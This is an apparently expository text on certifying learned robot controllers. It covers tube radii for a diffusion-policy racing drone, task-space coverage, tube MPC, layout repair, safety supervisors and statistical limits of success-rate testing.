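The first term bounds the error from adding the factors' effects separately. G bounds the logarithm that measures how strongly the factors interact, and M bounds its curvature. A quantity that stays between −G and G, and whose slope changes at a rate of at most M, can't be steeper than 2√(GM). The second term is the network's error η, counted three times because the composed score combines three network outputs. The last two terms apply when the tube is centered on a run of a training task. They bound how much the score changes when the factors move by δ₁ and δ₂ from that task to the new one.

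### From score error to plan error

A score error at one denoising step changes the plan that the network evaluates at the next, so errors can fade or grow as denoising proceeds. If two scores differ by at most ε at every step, and denoising starts from the same noise with both, the finished plans differ by at most C·ε, where C is the *denoising sensitivity*.

Suppose a plan is a single number, and each step multiplies the existing error by 0.9 and then adds 0.1ε. After 50 steps, C is about 1. If the multiplier is 1.2 instead, C is about 4,550.

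Real plans have many numbers, and each step may stretch some directions and shrink others. The simplest bound multiplies together the largest stretch from each step. If one step doubles the first number and halves the second, and the next step does the reverse, this bound gives a factor of 4, although the two steps together change nothing. For the third track with standard gates, the bound gives C ≈ 840,000, which means a tube radius of more than 700 km under the assumptions below.

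Mitra and colleagues therefore compute the matrix of derivatives at each step along one denoising path and multiply the matrices before measuring the stretch. For the same task, this gives C ≈ 4.04 with 50 denoising steps.

Training can also reduce the sensitivity. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls neighboring denoising paths together, so that score errors shrink before they reach the finished command. The resulting policies often did better than ordinary diffusion policies, especially with little training data. Too strong a penalty can remove valid options, for example by leaving a robot with only one way around a pillar. A certificate would still need a computed bound on C, because the penalty does not guarantee one.

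### From plan error to tube radius

The last link is the contraction recursion, with an extra term for the plan error. In each step, the distance between two runs shrinks by the factor λ, then grows by at most B times the difference between their plans, plus w. Since the plans differ by at most C·ε, two runs that start in the same state never get farther apart than

(B·C·ε + w)/(1 − λ).

For the third track with standard gates, Mitra and colleagues use B = 0.05, λ = 0.9 and w = 0.01. The radius they report corresponds to ε ≈ 1.72. The calculation goes as follows:

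- plan error: 4.04 × 1.72 ≈ 6.95
- push per step: 0.05 × 6.95 + 0.01 ≈ 0.357
- radius: 0.357/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.57 m

The half-width of the gate is 0.762 m, so the test fails by a wide margin. To pass, the push per step would have to stay below 0.0762. Subtracting w leaves 0.0662 for the policy's error, so ε would have to fall to 0.0662/(0.05 × 4.04) ≈ 0.33, about a fifth of its current value. Using 100 denoising steps reduces C to 2.26, which would reduce the radius to about 2.0 m at the same ε, but using more than 100 doesn't help.

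Even in this case, one of the better ones, the radii for the 20 tasks range from 2.46 m to 17.0 m, so the method certifies none of them.

In simulation the drone passed 98 of 104 gates, including 26 of 30 on held-out tasks and all seven on the third track with standard gates. A network trained on every task passed all 30 held-out gates. Counting gates somewhat overstates the policy's performance, because completing a task requires passing all its gates. The drone completed 15 of the 20 tasks and three of the six held-out ones.

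### Why the radius is so large

For the 14 training tasks, Mitra and colleagues compared the plan made with the composed score to the plan the same network makes when it receives both factors at once. They measured the actual difference, then calculated it in two increasingly pessimistic ways:

| Difference between the plans | Average | Relative to actual |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.095 m | 1 |
| Predicted from derivatives and the measured score errors | 0.562 m | 5.9 |
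| Bound with every score error in its worst direction | 0.938 m | 9.9 |

The largest factor, 5.9, comes from using derivatives, because the learned score pulls a displaced plan back toward plausible ones more strongly than its derivatives on the path indicate. Assuming the worst direction at every step contributes another factor of 1.7.

The certificate is even more pessimistic because it also applies the largest score error on the whole path to every denoising step, which is why the bound on the third track reaches 6.95.

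The bound on how changes in the plan affect the drone's motion is probably loose too. The distance between two plans combines all 128 numbers, so moving each of the 32 points by 0.1 m counts as 0.57 m. The formula then applies this full distance at every moment of the flight, even though the drone follows only a small part of the plan at a time.

The method fails for a policy that flies by camera. In a separate study, Mitra and colleagues had the drone fly through a single gate from 3 to 10 m away, using camera images and a noisy gyroscope. C was about 2,074 and ε about 1.95, which give a radius of about 2,000 m with the same B, λ and w.

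### Assumed constants

B, λ and w are set to default values, and nobody has measured them on this drone. The certificate's failure is therefore provisional, as a success would have been, because different values could change the result. On the third track, B = 0.0095 would bring the radius below the gate's half-width, while λ = 0.95 would double the radius to about 7 m.

The defaults seem too optimistic. If one point of the plan moves by 1 m, a drone that tracks its plan well should pass nearly 1 m from its old path, but the defaults allow a deviation of at most 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 m. A suitable λ also depends on the step length. At the simulator's 600 steps per second, λ = 0.9 would halve a deviation in about a hundredth of a second, which is far too fast for a drone's position.

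Mitra and colleagues also calculated an "empirical" radius, replacing the bound C with the amplification they measured. With 50 denoising steps, this radius is 0.59 m, which would fit through standard and wide gates. But the largest deviation they observed on the training tasks was 2.37 m, four times the radius. The deviation also exceeded the radius with 10, 20 and 30 steps. They attribute the mismatch to the default constants. If B alone were responsible, it would have to be at least 0.23, which would raise the 3.57 m radius to about 16 m.

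Some of the 2.37 m may come from a difference in timing, since a half-second delay at 5 m/s produces a 2.5 m difference in position. A certificate that compared the runs gate by gate could ignore such a delay.

### What the calculated bound leaves out

Even with measured constants, 3.57 m would not be a strict upper bound. The value C ≈ 4.04 describes the effect of very small score errors and drops terms that grow with ε². The comparison of plans shows that these terms are not small, since the prediction from derivatives was nearly six times the actual difference. On the training tasks, the neglected effects made the difference smaller, but they are not guaranteed to do so on every task. Only the version of the bound with the 700 km radius is strict.

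The calculation also fixes the random noise from which denoising starts. C changes with this noise, and it changes most on the held-out tasks, where it must be stable for a certificate to extend to new tasks. Averaged over ten choices of noise, C was between 5 and 10 for 13 of the 14 training tasks, but between about 10 and 60 for the held-out tasks. For some combinations of task and noise, it reached the hundreds.

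The measured ε is the difference between the composed score and the score the network gives when it receives both factors together, so it does not capture any error the two scores share. The tube therefore surrounds the run that the network would fly with both factors, and on a held-out task that run may itself fail. With both factors, the network missed one of the 30 held-out gates, and even a very narrow tube around that run would not have guaranteed success.

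### Checking whether the factors can be added

The same comparison is more useful as a check on the assumption behind the composed score. If the network's scores are accurate, the difference measures how strongly the factors interact, and computing it doesn't require flying the drone. Mitra and colleagues found an average difference of 0.45 on training tasks and 1.08 on held-out ones. When they made the expert's behavior depend on the combination of factors, the difference rose and the share of held-out gates passed fell from 87% to 37%. The network that received both factors at once was unaffected.

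The difference doesn't predict individual failures well. Relative to the effect of gate size on the score, it was largest for the sixth track with narrow gates, where the drone passed only one of three gates. But the drone passed nine of ten gates on the fourth track, where the relative difference was 1.50, and only one of two on the eighth, where it was 1.07.

Sharing one network mattered a great deal. When 12 separately trained networks supplied the scores for the same sum, the drone passed three of the 30 held-out gates. The amount of training data also mattered. The theorem suggests that training can cover each track and each gate size at least once, which takes far fewer tasks than covering every combination. With such sparse training, the shared network passed only 36% to 50% of held-out gates. It passed 3% to 16% without the blanks in training, so the method helps, but a bound on the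 score error does not ensure that the drone completes the race.

The theorem covers only new combinations of values that appeared in training. In the camera study, the drone succeeded in 63.3% of flights at venues it had seen in training and 36.7% at a swimming pool it had not. No term in the bound limits how the network behaves at a new venue such as the pool.

### Covering a range of tasks

Many task parameters, such as payload and friction, are numbers, so we can ask how far a controller can move from the values it was designed for. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026) answer this in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* by looking only at performance, without using a tube.

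Let J(θ, π) be the performance of controller π on the task with parameters θ, where higher is better. The parameters can change the goal as well as the physics, so J already applies the new task's own standard. A controller designed for θ and used on θ′ loses J(θ, π) − J(θ′, π). Suppose this loss is at most L per unit of distance between the tasks, for all tasks within a distance r. If we can tolerate a loss of τ, the controller covers every task within

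min(r, τ/L).

We can apply this to the doorway robot by using its margin as J. Suppose the margin is 0.12 m with no payload, and each kilogram reduces it by at most 0.02 m, for payloads up to 10 kg. A tolerance of 0.10 m covers payloads up to 5 kg and leaves a margin of at least 0.02 m, so every undisturbed run in that range succeeds.

If disturbances can move the robot by 0.10 m, the margin must stay above 0.10 m. The tolerance is then less than 0.02 m, and the covered payload range shrinks to less than 1 kg. Even this range holds only if the payload doesn't widen the tube, and it may well do so, because the robot is heavier but has the same motors.

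In general, coverage implies success if some level of performance guarantees success and the controller exceeds that level on its original task by more than the tolerance. Without such a level, coverage can mean very little, because a controller that fails every task equally badly loses no performance on a new one. Cho and colleagues warn that a small loss "does not certify absolute performance at the target".

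Averages can also hide failures. Suppose a controller balances a pole for 500 steps on average, and the tolerance is a drop of 100 steps. An average of 400 on the new task is within the tolerance whether every attempt lasts 400 steps or a fifth of the attempts fail immediately and the rest last 500.

The loss also depends on direction, so an ordinary distance between tasks, which is the same both ways, cannot express it. Cho and colleagues give an example with two controllers, one that always chooses A and one that always chooses B. In the first task A earns 10 and B earns 0, and in the second A earns 5 and B earns 8. A controller loses at most 5 when moved from the first task to the second, but can lose 8 when moved back. With a tolerance of 6, the first task therefore covers the second, but the second does not cover the first.

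Training is partly random, so several runs for the same task can produce different controllers. Taking the largest loss over a set of controllers makes the guarantee hold for whichever one the engineer installs.

A bound based on performance avoids some of the conservatism of one based on a physical model. If the floor becomes slippery in a room the robot never enters, the model-based bound may get much worse even though the robot loses no performance.

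### How many controllers a range needs

The *task-space complexity* is the smallest number of tasks whose controllers together cover the whole range. If each controller covers a ball of tasks, halving the tolerance halves the ball's radius, so we need about four times as many controllers for two task parameters and 64 times as many for six.

Cho and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems. One is a mass on a spring with a damper, where they varied the stiffness and the damping over a grid of 10,000 combinations. The other is CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. There they varied the pole's length and the cart's mass over 400 combinations, and trained five neural-network controllers for each. A simple procedure then chose the tasks, always taking the one that covers the most remaining grid points. The number it needed depended heavily on how they calculated the covered regions:

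| Covered region | Spring | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| All grid points within the tolerance | 4 | 31 |
| Largest valid ball, up to radius r | 40 | 95 |
| Ball from the largest loss rate on the grid | 113 | 178 |
| Ball from an estimated loss rate, plus 10% | 139 | 229 |

The spring system needs 4 controllers if we test every combination and 139 if we rely on estimated rates. Using balls raises the number from 4 to 40 because a ball applies the strictest limit in every direction. A CartPole controller, for example, may tolerate a large change in the cart's mass but only a small change in the pole's length, and a ball restricts both to the small change. Calculating each radius from the largest loss rate raises the number from 40 to 113 because it assumes that the loss grows at that rate in every direction.

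The estimated rates also make the result a test rather than a proof, because a search for the largest loss rate may miss it, just as sampled slopes can miss a network's steepest point. At new parameter values inside the balls, the spring controllers met the tolerance in all 2,780 cases. The CartPole controllers met it in 4,557 of 4,580 cases, and the worst loss was 1.37 times the tolerance.

A proof for all values between the grid points requires a guaranteed upper bound on the rate. The balls must also cover the grid after each radius shrinks by the greatest distance from any task to its nearest grid point. For the spring, this reduction raises the number of controllers from 139 to 211.

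The method reduces the number of controllers to install, but it still requires training a controller for every candidate task before choosing among them. For CartPole, it chose 229 controllers from a pool of 2,000.

### Scoring runs on unseen tasks

When no bound is available, engineers usually run the policy on new tasks and count successes. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes a more detailed score for policies trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by rewards.

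They consider sequences of reach-avoid tasks that change in a regular way. For example, a car has to drive around an obstacle to a goal, and both its starting point and the goal shift left by one unit from each task to the next. From examples on the first few tasks, a neural network learns a function F of the state and the task number that should satisfy four conditions:

- F is at least zero at the safe states of a run.
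- F falls by at least a fixed amount in every step until the run reaches the goal.
- F is lower at the start of each task than at the goal of the task before.
- F is negative at every unsafe state.

As with the functions for random disturbances, a run that satisfies the first two conditions must reach the goal, because F would otherwise fall below zero. It can't enter an unsafe state on the way, because F would be negative there.

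Subramanian and colleagues prove that if all four conditions hold on a set of example runs, those runs succeed. The theorem doesn't extend to any other run. A planner produced the examples and labeled each one as a success or failure, so their outcomes were already known.

They then run each policy on unseen tasks and count the states at which a condition fails. If a car heads for where the goal used to be, F should stop falling near the point where the car goes the wrong way, whereas a count of successes would show only that the car failed.

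The experiments tested ten learning algorithms on simulated cars and robot arms. The cars had five training tasks and 15 unseen tasks, the arms had four training tasks and six unseen tasks, and each experiment was run ten times. Algorithms with a lower percentage of violations solved more of the unseen tasks. With obstacles, most algorithms did badly, and some runs had violations at more than 90% of their states.

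Part of this agreement is built into the score. Every step after a collision counts as a violation, so a policy that crashes early automatically gets a bad score. Computing the score also requires running the policy on the new tasks, which already shows whether it solves them. The score can still help compare policies that all fail, or find when a run went wrong.

F was trained only on the first few tasks, so it also has to generalize. On the fifteenth unseen task, a violation may come from an error in F rather than in the policy. F's measure of progress also comes from the planner's routes, so a policy that takes a longer way around the obstacle may register violations for moving away from the goal and still arrive safely.

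## What to change when the margin is too small

Suppose a draft raises the side wind on the doorway robot from 0.03 to 0.06 m/s. The disturbance bound w rises from 10 mm to 13 mm per step, and with λ = 0.9 the tube radius approaches 0.13 m. The margin at the disc is still 0.12 m, so the test fails.

To get the certificate back, an engineer can raise the margin by moving the nominal trajectory or changing the scene, or narrow the tube by strengthening the feedback or retraining the policy. The engineer can also accept a higher risk level, which weakens the claim until the existing margin is enough.

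### Moving the nominal trajectory

The doorway robot can drive 2 cm farther into the disc. This increases its depth to 0.14 m and leaves its clearance at the door frame at 0.15 m, so both exceed the required 0.13 m. If the policy takes the stopping point as an input, the change requires a new check of the tube. Otherwise, the policy must be retrained. If the disc had a radius of only 0.12 m, no stopping point would be deep enough.

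Robots that replan as they go can leave this room automatically. In *tube model predictive control*, the planner ignores disturbances but works with *tightened* constraints, which are the original ones shrunk by the tube. A simple feedback rule then keeps the robot in the tube:

command = planned command + K × (actual state − planned state),

where K is a fixed matrix of gains. The planner tightens the limits on commands too. If the motors can deliver 1.4 m/s² and the correction may need 0.5, the plan can use only 0.9.

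The allowance usually grows along the plan, because the prediction starts from the measured state. For a two-wheeled balancing robot, *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) computes the allowance at each step by multiplying the previous step's allowance by 0.815 and adding the allowance for one step's disturbance. This is the same recursion as for the tube radius, so the allowance never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.815) ≈ 5.4 times the one-step allowance.

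In *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (2026), a spacecraft has to stay within 500 m of the center of a corridor. The controller plans with a tighter limit, which by the end of the plan is about 14% smaller under medium disturbances and about 30% smaller under extreme ones. If tightening reduces the limit to zero, no valid plan exists, and the spacecraft falls back on an ordinary linear-quadratic regulator, which doesn't guarantee that it will stay in the corridor.

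Racing cars pay in speed as well as space. In *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (2026), tightening keeps the planned path away from the track's edges and withholds some acceleration later in the plan. The tube size σ is itself a variable in the plan. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) gives its rate of change as

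dσ/dt = −(β − L)·σ + f,

where β is the contraction rate, L measures how fast the disturbance grows with the deviation, and f is the uncertainty at the planned state and command. Aggressive maneuvers widen the tube and calm driving lets it shrink. The planner can therefore take a corner more gently in order to pass closer to the edge.

If the noise is random and has no upper limit, no tube contains every run. *Trajectory Optimization of Stochastic Systems under Chance Constraints via Set Erosion* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) shrinks the safe region by the radius of a tube that contains the whole run with probability 1 − δ. If a noise-free plan stays inside the smaller region, the real run is safe with at least that probability, so an ordinary planner can find the plan.

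### Changing the scene

Sometimes it is easier to change the layout than the controller. In *Making Task Abstractions Executable*, Kim, Back and colleagues (2026) keep the controller, the order of events and the timing fixed, and change only lengths in the layout. Their simulated robot, a disc with a radius of 0.120 m, must complete three two-second stages and end each one close to a target and almost at rest. One course has a door that is too narrow, one has checkpoints too close to the walls, and one has targets too far apart.

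The controller is a linear-quadratic regulator, not a neural network. Applying the method to a learned policy would require adding the policy's error to the noise.

Random accelerations with an average of zero disturb the robot. Let e be the tracking error, which combines the errors in position and velocity. Kim and colleagues measure it with a quadratic function,

V(e) = eᵀPe,

and choose the matrix P so that V falls by |e|² in each step without noise. (A function that falls in this way as a system settles is called a *Lyapunov function*.) Noise raises the expected value of V by at most some constant β per step, so

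expected V after one step ≤ V(e) − |e|² + β ≤ V(e) + β.

After H steps, the expected value is at most m = E[V(e₀)] + Hβ, where E[V(e₀)] is its average at the start.

By *Markov's inequality*, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most m reaches m/δ with probability at most δ. To cover the whole run and not only its last step, we freeze V when it first reaches ρ = m/δ. The frozen value still averages at most m, so the probability that V ever reaches ρ during the run is at most δ.

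The states with V(e) ≤ ρ form an ellipsoid around the planned state, and this ellipsoid is the tube's cross-section. At δ = 0.5, it extends 0.0421 m in position and 0.115 m/s in velocity along each axis. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and between two actions the position error can grow by at most 0.05 times the velocity error. The door therefore needs a half-width of

0.120 + 0.0421 + 0.05 × 0.115 ≈ 0.168 m.

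The original half-width was about 0.115 m, which is less than the robot's own radius.

The motors are too weak for the course with distant targets. The robot accelerates for half of each stage and brakes for the other half, so covering a distance d in T seconds takes an acceleration of 4d/T². The original stages are 1.6 m long and need 1.6 m/s², but the motors can deliver only 1.4. Feedback may need 0.462 of that, which leaves 0.938 and limits each stage to 0.94 m. The certified course is therefore 2.8 m long instead of 4.8 m. Changing the scene in this way may leave the robot doing an easier job than its owner wanted.

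All these requirements are linear inequalities in the editable lengths. Kim and colleagues' repair method picks the most violated inequality, changes the layout just enough to satisfy it with a small surplus κ, and repeats. Each change brings the layout closer to every layout that satisfies all the inequalities with that surplus. If the nearest such layout is initially a distance D away, the method makes at most about (D/κ)² changes. For the long course, this bound is about six million, but the method made 72. Quadratic programming, a standard optimization method, finds the nearest valid layout directly, and its edits were slightly smaller.

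Kim and colleagues then simulated 1,200 runs, using the same 100 sets of random disturbances for all four layouts of a course:

| Layout | Door | Checkpoints | Distant targets | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 300 |
| Geometry checks only | 1 | 12 | 99 | 112 of 300 |
| Certified, step-by-step repair | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 of 300 |
| Certified, quadratic programming | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 of 300 |

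The geometry checks account for the robot's width and the acceleration of the undisturbed run, but not for tracking errors. They leave about half a millimeter on each side at the door, so it is not surprising that the robot got through only once in 100 runs. The comparison shows that the layout needs some allowance for tracking errors, but a rule of thumb such as "add 5 cm on each side" might have worked as well.

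On the course with distant targets, the layout with only geometry checks was uncertified. The motors hit their limit in all 100 runs, but the robot still succeeded in 99 of them.

### Strengthening the feedback

The doorway robot's controller subtracts 15% of any deviation in each step, while the physics adds 5%. A stronger correction lowers λ, but it also passes on more of the sensor's 20 mm error, which raises w. With the stronger wind, the results are as follows:

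| Correction per step | λ | w | Tube radius | Largest correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.90 | 13 mm | 130 mm | 23 mm |
| 20% | 0.85 | 14 mm | 93 mm | 23 mm |
| 40% | 0.65 | 18 mm | 51 mm | 29 mm |
| 105% | 0 | 31 mm | 31 mm | 54 mm |

A correction of 20% is enough to fit the tube inside the 120 mm margin, and it hardly increases the load on the motors. Each further increase helps less. If the motors can correct at most 30 mm per step, as in the earlier example, a 40% correction is close to the limit and 105% is impossible. Delays, which this calculation leaves out, can also make a strong correction unstable.

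A neural network has no single parameter that an engineer can adjust when the margin is too small. The engineer can instead put a tracking controller between the policy and the motors, or train the controller together with its contraction metric, as Sun and colleagues did. The method in *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) updates the tracking gain after each planning step to shrink the tube, then uses the smaller tube in the next plan.

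### Fixing the tube first

With a *spatiotemporal tube*, the engineer reverses the usual order, first drawing a tube that lies entirely within the task's requirements and then building a controller that keeps the robot inside it. For the doorway robot, the tube would pass between the door posts and end inside the disc.

*Approximation-Free Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Spatiotemporal Tubes* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025) gives each coordinate x a lower wall L(t) and an upper wall U(t). An optimizer shapes the walls so that the task's robustness value is positive everywhere between them. It checks sampled points and adds an allowance for the gaps between samples, much as grid checks do for contraction metrics.

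The controller then needs only the robot's relative position between the walls,

z = (2x − U − L)/(U − L),

which is −1 at the lower wall, 0 in the middle and 1 at the upper wall. The command is

u = −k · 4/((U − L)(1 − z²)) · ln((1 + z)/(1 − z)),

where k is a positive constant. This command grows without limit as the robot approaches a wall, so no bounded disturbance can push the robot through. The formula contains neither a model of the robot nor the size of the disturbance.

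The proof assumes that the command can grow without limit as the state approaches a wall. At 99% of the way from the middle to a wall, the command is about 180 times as large as at 50%. Real motors saturate long before that, and the proof then no longer applies. Like Knuth and colleagues' feedback, the method also requires one independent command for each state variable.

In *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025), the same researchers drop the requirement of one command per variable. They give the tube a round cross-section and forbid any command that would let the robot leave it. But this version needs a model of the robot, and there must always be a permitted command that can keep the robot inside the tube.

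A tube drawn in advance is little use if the obstacles move. Upadhyay, Das and Jagtap (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Tubes for Probabilistic Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Task in Uncertain Dynamic Environment*, build the tube during the run. Its center moves toward the goal and away from obstacles whose positions are uncertain, and its radius shrinks near them. They tested the method on mobile robots, a drone and a robot arm. The method guarantees a minimum probability of avoiding each obstacle at each moment. The probability of avoiding every obstacle throughout the run can be much lower, as it can with separate radii for each time step.

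### Overriding the policy

A supervisor can leave the policy unchanged and replace only its unsafe commands. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* applies this to robot arms that learn handwriting motions from demonstrations. Before the run, software divides the hand's positions and velocities into cells. For each cell and command, it computes every cell the hand could reach under the allowed disturbances. It then finds the *winning set*, the cells from which some sequence of commands is certain to reach the goal safely.

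During the run, the supervisor predicts which cells the hand could reach under the proposed command. If all those cells are in the winning set, the arm executes the command. Otherwise, the supervisor chooses a certified command close to the learned motion.

In 300 simulated trials, 283 of them with obstacles, pushes or both, the arm succeeded 95.67% of the time with the supervisor. It succeeded 65.67% of the time with an existing safety filter, which adjusts the learned velocity using hand-designed functions. The arm had no collisions under the supervisor but collided in 18% of trials under the filter. After a deviation, it returned to its learned path in 93.33% of cases with the supervisor and 53.33% with the filter. The supervised motion was less smooth, probably because the supervisor chooses from a finite list of accelerations. The filter ran with the settings from its original paper,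 so tuning it for these tasks might narrow the gap.

The supervisor's 13 failures were mainly timeouts and joint-limit violations, and 12 of them involved neural-network policies. The cells describe the hand but not the joints, so a certified command can still bend a joint past its limit. The timeouts may come from policies that circle inside the winning set without ever reaching the goal. Such a policy would pass every check, because each command that stays in the set keeps the goal reachable.

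The guarantee also requires an accurate map of the obstacles, a safety distance that covers the arm's tool, and actual accelerations that differ from the commanded ones by no more than the disturbance bound. When obstacles move, a server has to recompute the winning set during the run. If the server finds no winning set, the arm may execute the policy's uncertified command.

### Retraining on states from the tube

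Retraining can correct the policy itself, but it invalidates the old certificate because the new network has a different nominal run, error and λ. Engineers have to measure all three again.

The tube can supply the training data. *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC* (2021) introduced this idea, using a tube planner as the expert for a drone policy. A single demonstration shows the expert's commands along only one path. But the tube contains the states to which disturbances could push the drone, and the expert's feedback rule gives the right command for each. Software can therefore add these states and commands to the training data without flying the drone there.

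For a drone with eight state variables, the tube's bounding box has 16 faces and 256 corners. Sampling the center of each face was enough, and the drone usually flew better that way than with samples at every corner.

The test was a simulated figure-eight flight in wind forces of 25–30% of the drone's weight. A flight succeeded if it stayed within all state limits. Ordinary behavior cloning succeeded in less than 1% of flights, while DAgger reached 98% with seven demonstrations. With random disturbances added during training, cloning reached 95% with 14 demonstrations and DAgger reached 100% with 10. Training with samples from the tube reached 100% with one demonstration.

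Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, extended the method to acrobatic flight. There, finding the expert's command for each extra state would require solving a large optimization problem, so they used a linear approximation and corrected for its error with a second demonstration. A real drone learned to do a 360-degree flip from two demonstrations and less than 100 seconds of training.

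These success rates are not certificates, because the tube contains the expert's runs and the network only approximates the expert. A proof would need a bound on the approximation error at every state in the tube, and a w large enough to cover that error. The 2021 tube also came from simulations with random disturbances, which can miss the worst case.

### Accepting a higher risk level

For a worst-case certificate, accepting risk means lowering w so that the certificate no longer covers every run. Suppose the wind at the doorway exceeds 0.045 m/s in 1% of runs. Covering winds up to that speed requires w = 11.5 mm, which gives a radius of 0.115 m. The test passes, and at least 99% of runs succeed.

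The layout study accepts far more risk. At δ = 0.5, its certificate guarantees only that at least half of all runs succeed. The tube's radius grows as 1/√δ, and the robot must end each stage within 0.043 m of its target, so

0.0421 × √(0.5/δ) ≤ 0.043,

which requires δ to be at least about 0.48. The speed limit at the target gives almost the same result. Moving the target doesn't help, because the tolerance around it stays the same.

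At δ = 0.05, the radius would be 0.133 m. Feedback alone could require an acceleration of 1.46 m/s², more than the motors can deliver, so the method couldn't certify even a robot that is supposed to stand still. To certify a 95% success rate with the same tolerances, noise and starting errors would have to be about a third as large.

The robot succeeded in all 600 runs on certified layouts, and its tracking error never left the tube, although the bound allows it to leave in half of them. The gap arises partly because the derivation drops the term −|e|², which represents how feedback shrinks errors, and partly because Markov's inequality uses only the average of V and so has to allow for very rare, very large values.

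A sharper inequality can lower the risk without widening the tube nearly as much. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, derive a radius proportional to

√(a·n + b·log(1/δ)),

where n is the number of state variables and a and b are constants. With four state variables and typical constants (a = 2.40, b = 2.28), the two kinds of tube widen as follows, each relative to its own width at δ = 0.5:

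| Risk level δ | Markov's inequality | Logarithmic bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 1.5 |

Markov's inequality needs only the average and covariance of the noise. The sharper, logarithmic bound also requires large disturbances to be about as rare as under a normal distribution. That holds for any noise with an average of zero and a fixed maximum size, but it may not hold for wind with occasional violent gusts.

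The choice of inequality also determines how much the tube narrows when an engineer accepts a higher risk δ. Doubling δ narrows the tube by 29% under Markov's inequality, but raising δ tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, narrows it by only 11% under the logarithmic bound. A modest increase in the doorway robot's feedback makes more room than that.

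## Comparing certificates with observed success rates

The certificate for the repaired layouts guaranteed success in at least half of all runs, and the robot succeeded in all 600. The racing drone had no certificate but passed 26 of 30 gates on held-out tasks. An observed success rate can be higher than the certified rate without contradicting it, because the certificate covers every disturbance or distribution that its assumptions allow, while the observed rate describes only a sample of runs under the conditions of one test.

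### 99% success without a worst-case certificate

Suppose the pushes on the doorway robot act along its direction of travel and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 22.5 mm. If the loop shrinks every deviation by exactly λ = 0.9 per step, the robot's final position has a standard deviation of 22.5/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 52 mm. The robot misses the disc if it stops more than 120 mm (2.3 standard deviations) short, so about 99% of runs succeed.

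No worst-case certificate can cover these pushes, because a normal distribution has no largest value. Pushes larger than any chosen bound w remain possible, and a few of them in the wrong direction make the robot miss. A certificate for smaller pushes is possible but useless here. The margin limits w to 12 mm, and about 59% of the pushes are larger than that, so practically no run meets the certificate's conditions from start to finish. The calculation above is, however, a probabilistic certificate, provided the distribution is right.

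Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, point out that under persistent Gaussian noise a system eventually leaves any bounded region, however good its controller is. Their guarantee therefore covers a fixed number of steps. A guarantee for unlimited time would require the noise to be bounded.

### What a number of runs can establish

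If a robot fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 4.9% at p = 1% and lower for any higher p, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. In general, n runs without a failure give a bound of about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than one run in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

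When some runs fail, the *Wilson interval* is a common choice. It contains every success rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p, where the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of runs. For 95 successes in 100 runs, the interval goes from 89% to 98%.

Comparing two policies takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% requires about 356 independent runs of each policy. This assumes a test with a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

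### Repeated runs of one scene

These formulas assume that each run is drawn independently from the conditions of interest. Ten runs from the same initial state may all succeed or fail for the same reason.

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how repeatable results are on a real, low-cost arm. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. Every trained network was tested on the same ten arrangements of the balls, and in twelve cases Cowling repeated the test without changing the network. The number of successes differed between the test and its repeat by an average of 2 out of 10. Of the 120 repeated arrangements, 40 changed from success to failure or back, compared with the 44 expected if the arrangement had no effect on success. A single success on an arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the network reliably succeeds on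 it.

The arrangement did matter somewhat. After a success, the second attempt succeeded in 39 of 56 cases, and after a failure in 23 of 44. Even a weak correlation is costly when a test repeats each scene many times. If two runs from the same start have a correlation of ρ, and each start is used m times, n runs carry as much information as

n/(1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. For ten starts with ten runs each and ρ = 0.2, the 100 runs count as about 36. The interval for 95 successes then widens to roughly 83 to 99%. More repeats of the same ten starts would narrow it very little.

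Training adds another source of variation. Cowling trained four copies of SmolVLA, a small pretrained policy, on the same 50 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The copies succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of their ten runs. The arm never started moving in 1, 0, 5 and 2 of the ten runs, which explains only part of the difference. A certificate applies to one trained network, which is also what a buyer receives, whereas a success rate averaged over several copies describes the training method.

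Scoring errors also affect observed success rates. Cowling compared the operator's score sheet with the recordings and found that they disagreed in 27 of 1,340 runs, or 2%. Errors of that size hardly affect a comparison between 40% and 70%, but they could easily hide the difference between 97% and 99%.

### Stopping early

A robot that fails in 1% of runs has only a 5% chance of completing 300 runs in a row without a failure. But if the engineer blames each failure on bad luck and restarts the count, the robot will eventually complete such a series, after about 1,900 runs on average. Reporting only the last 300 runs would make the robot look more reliable than it is.

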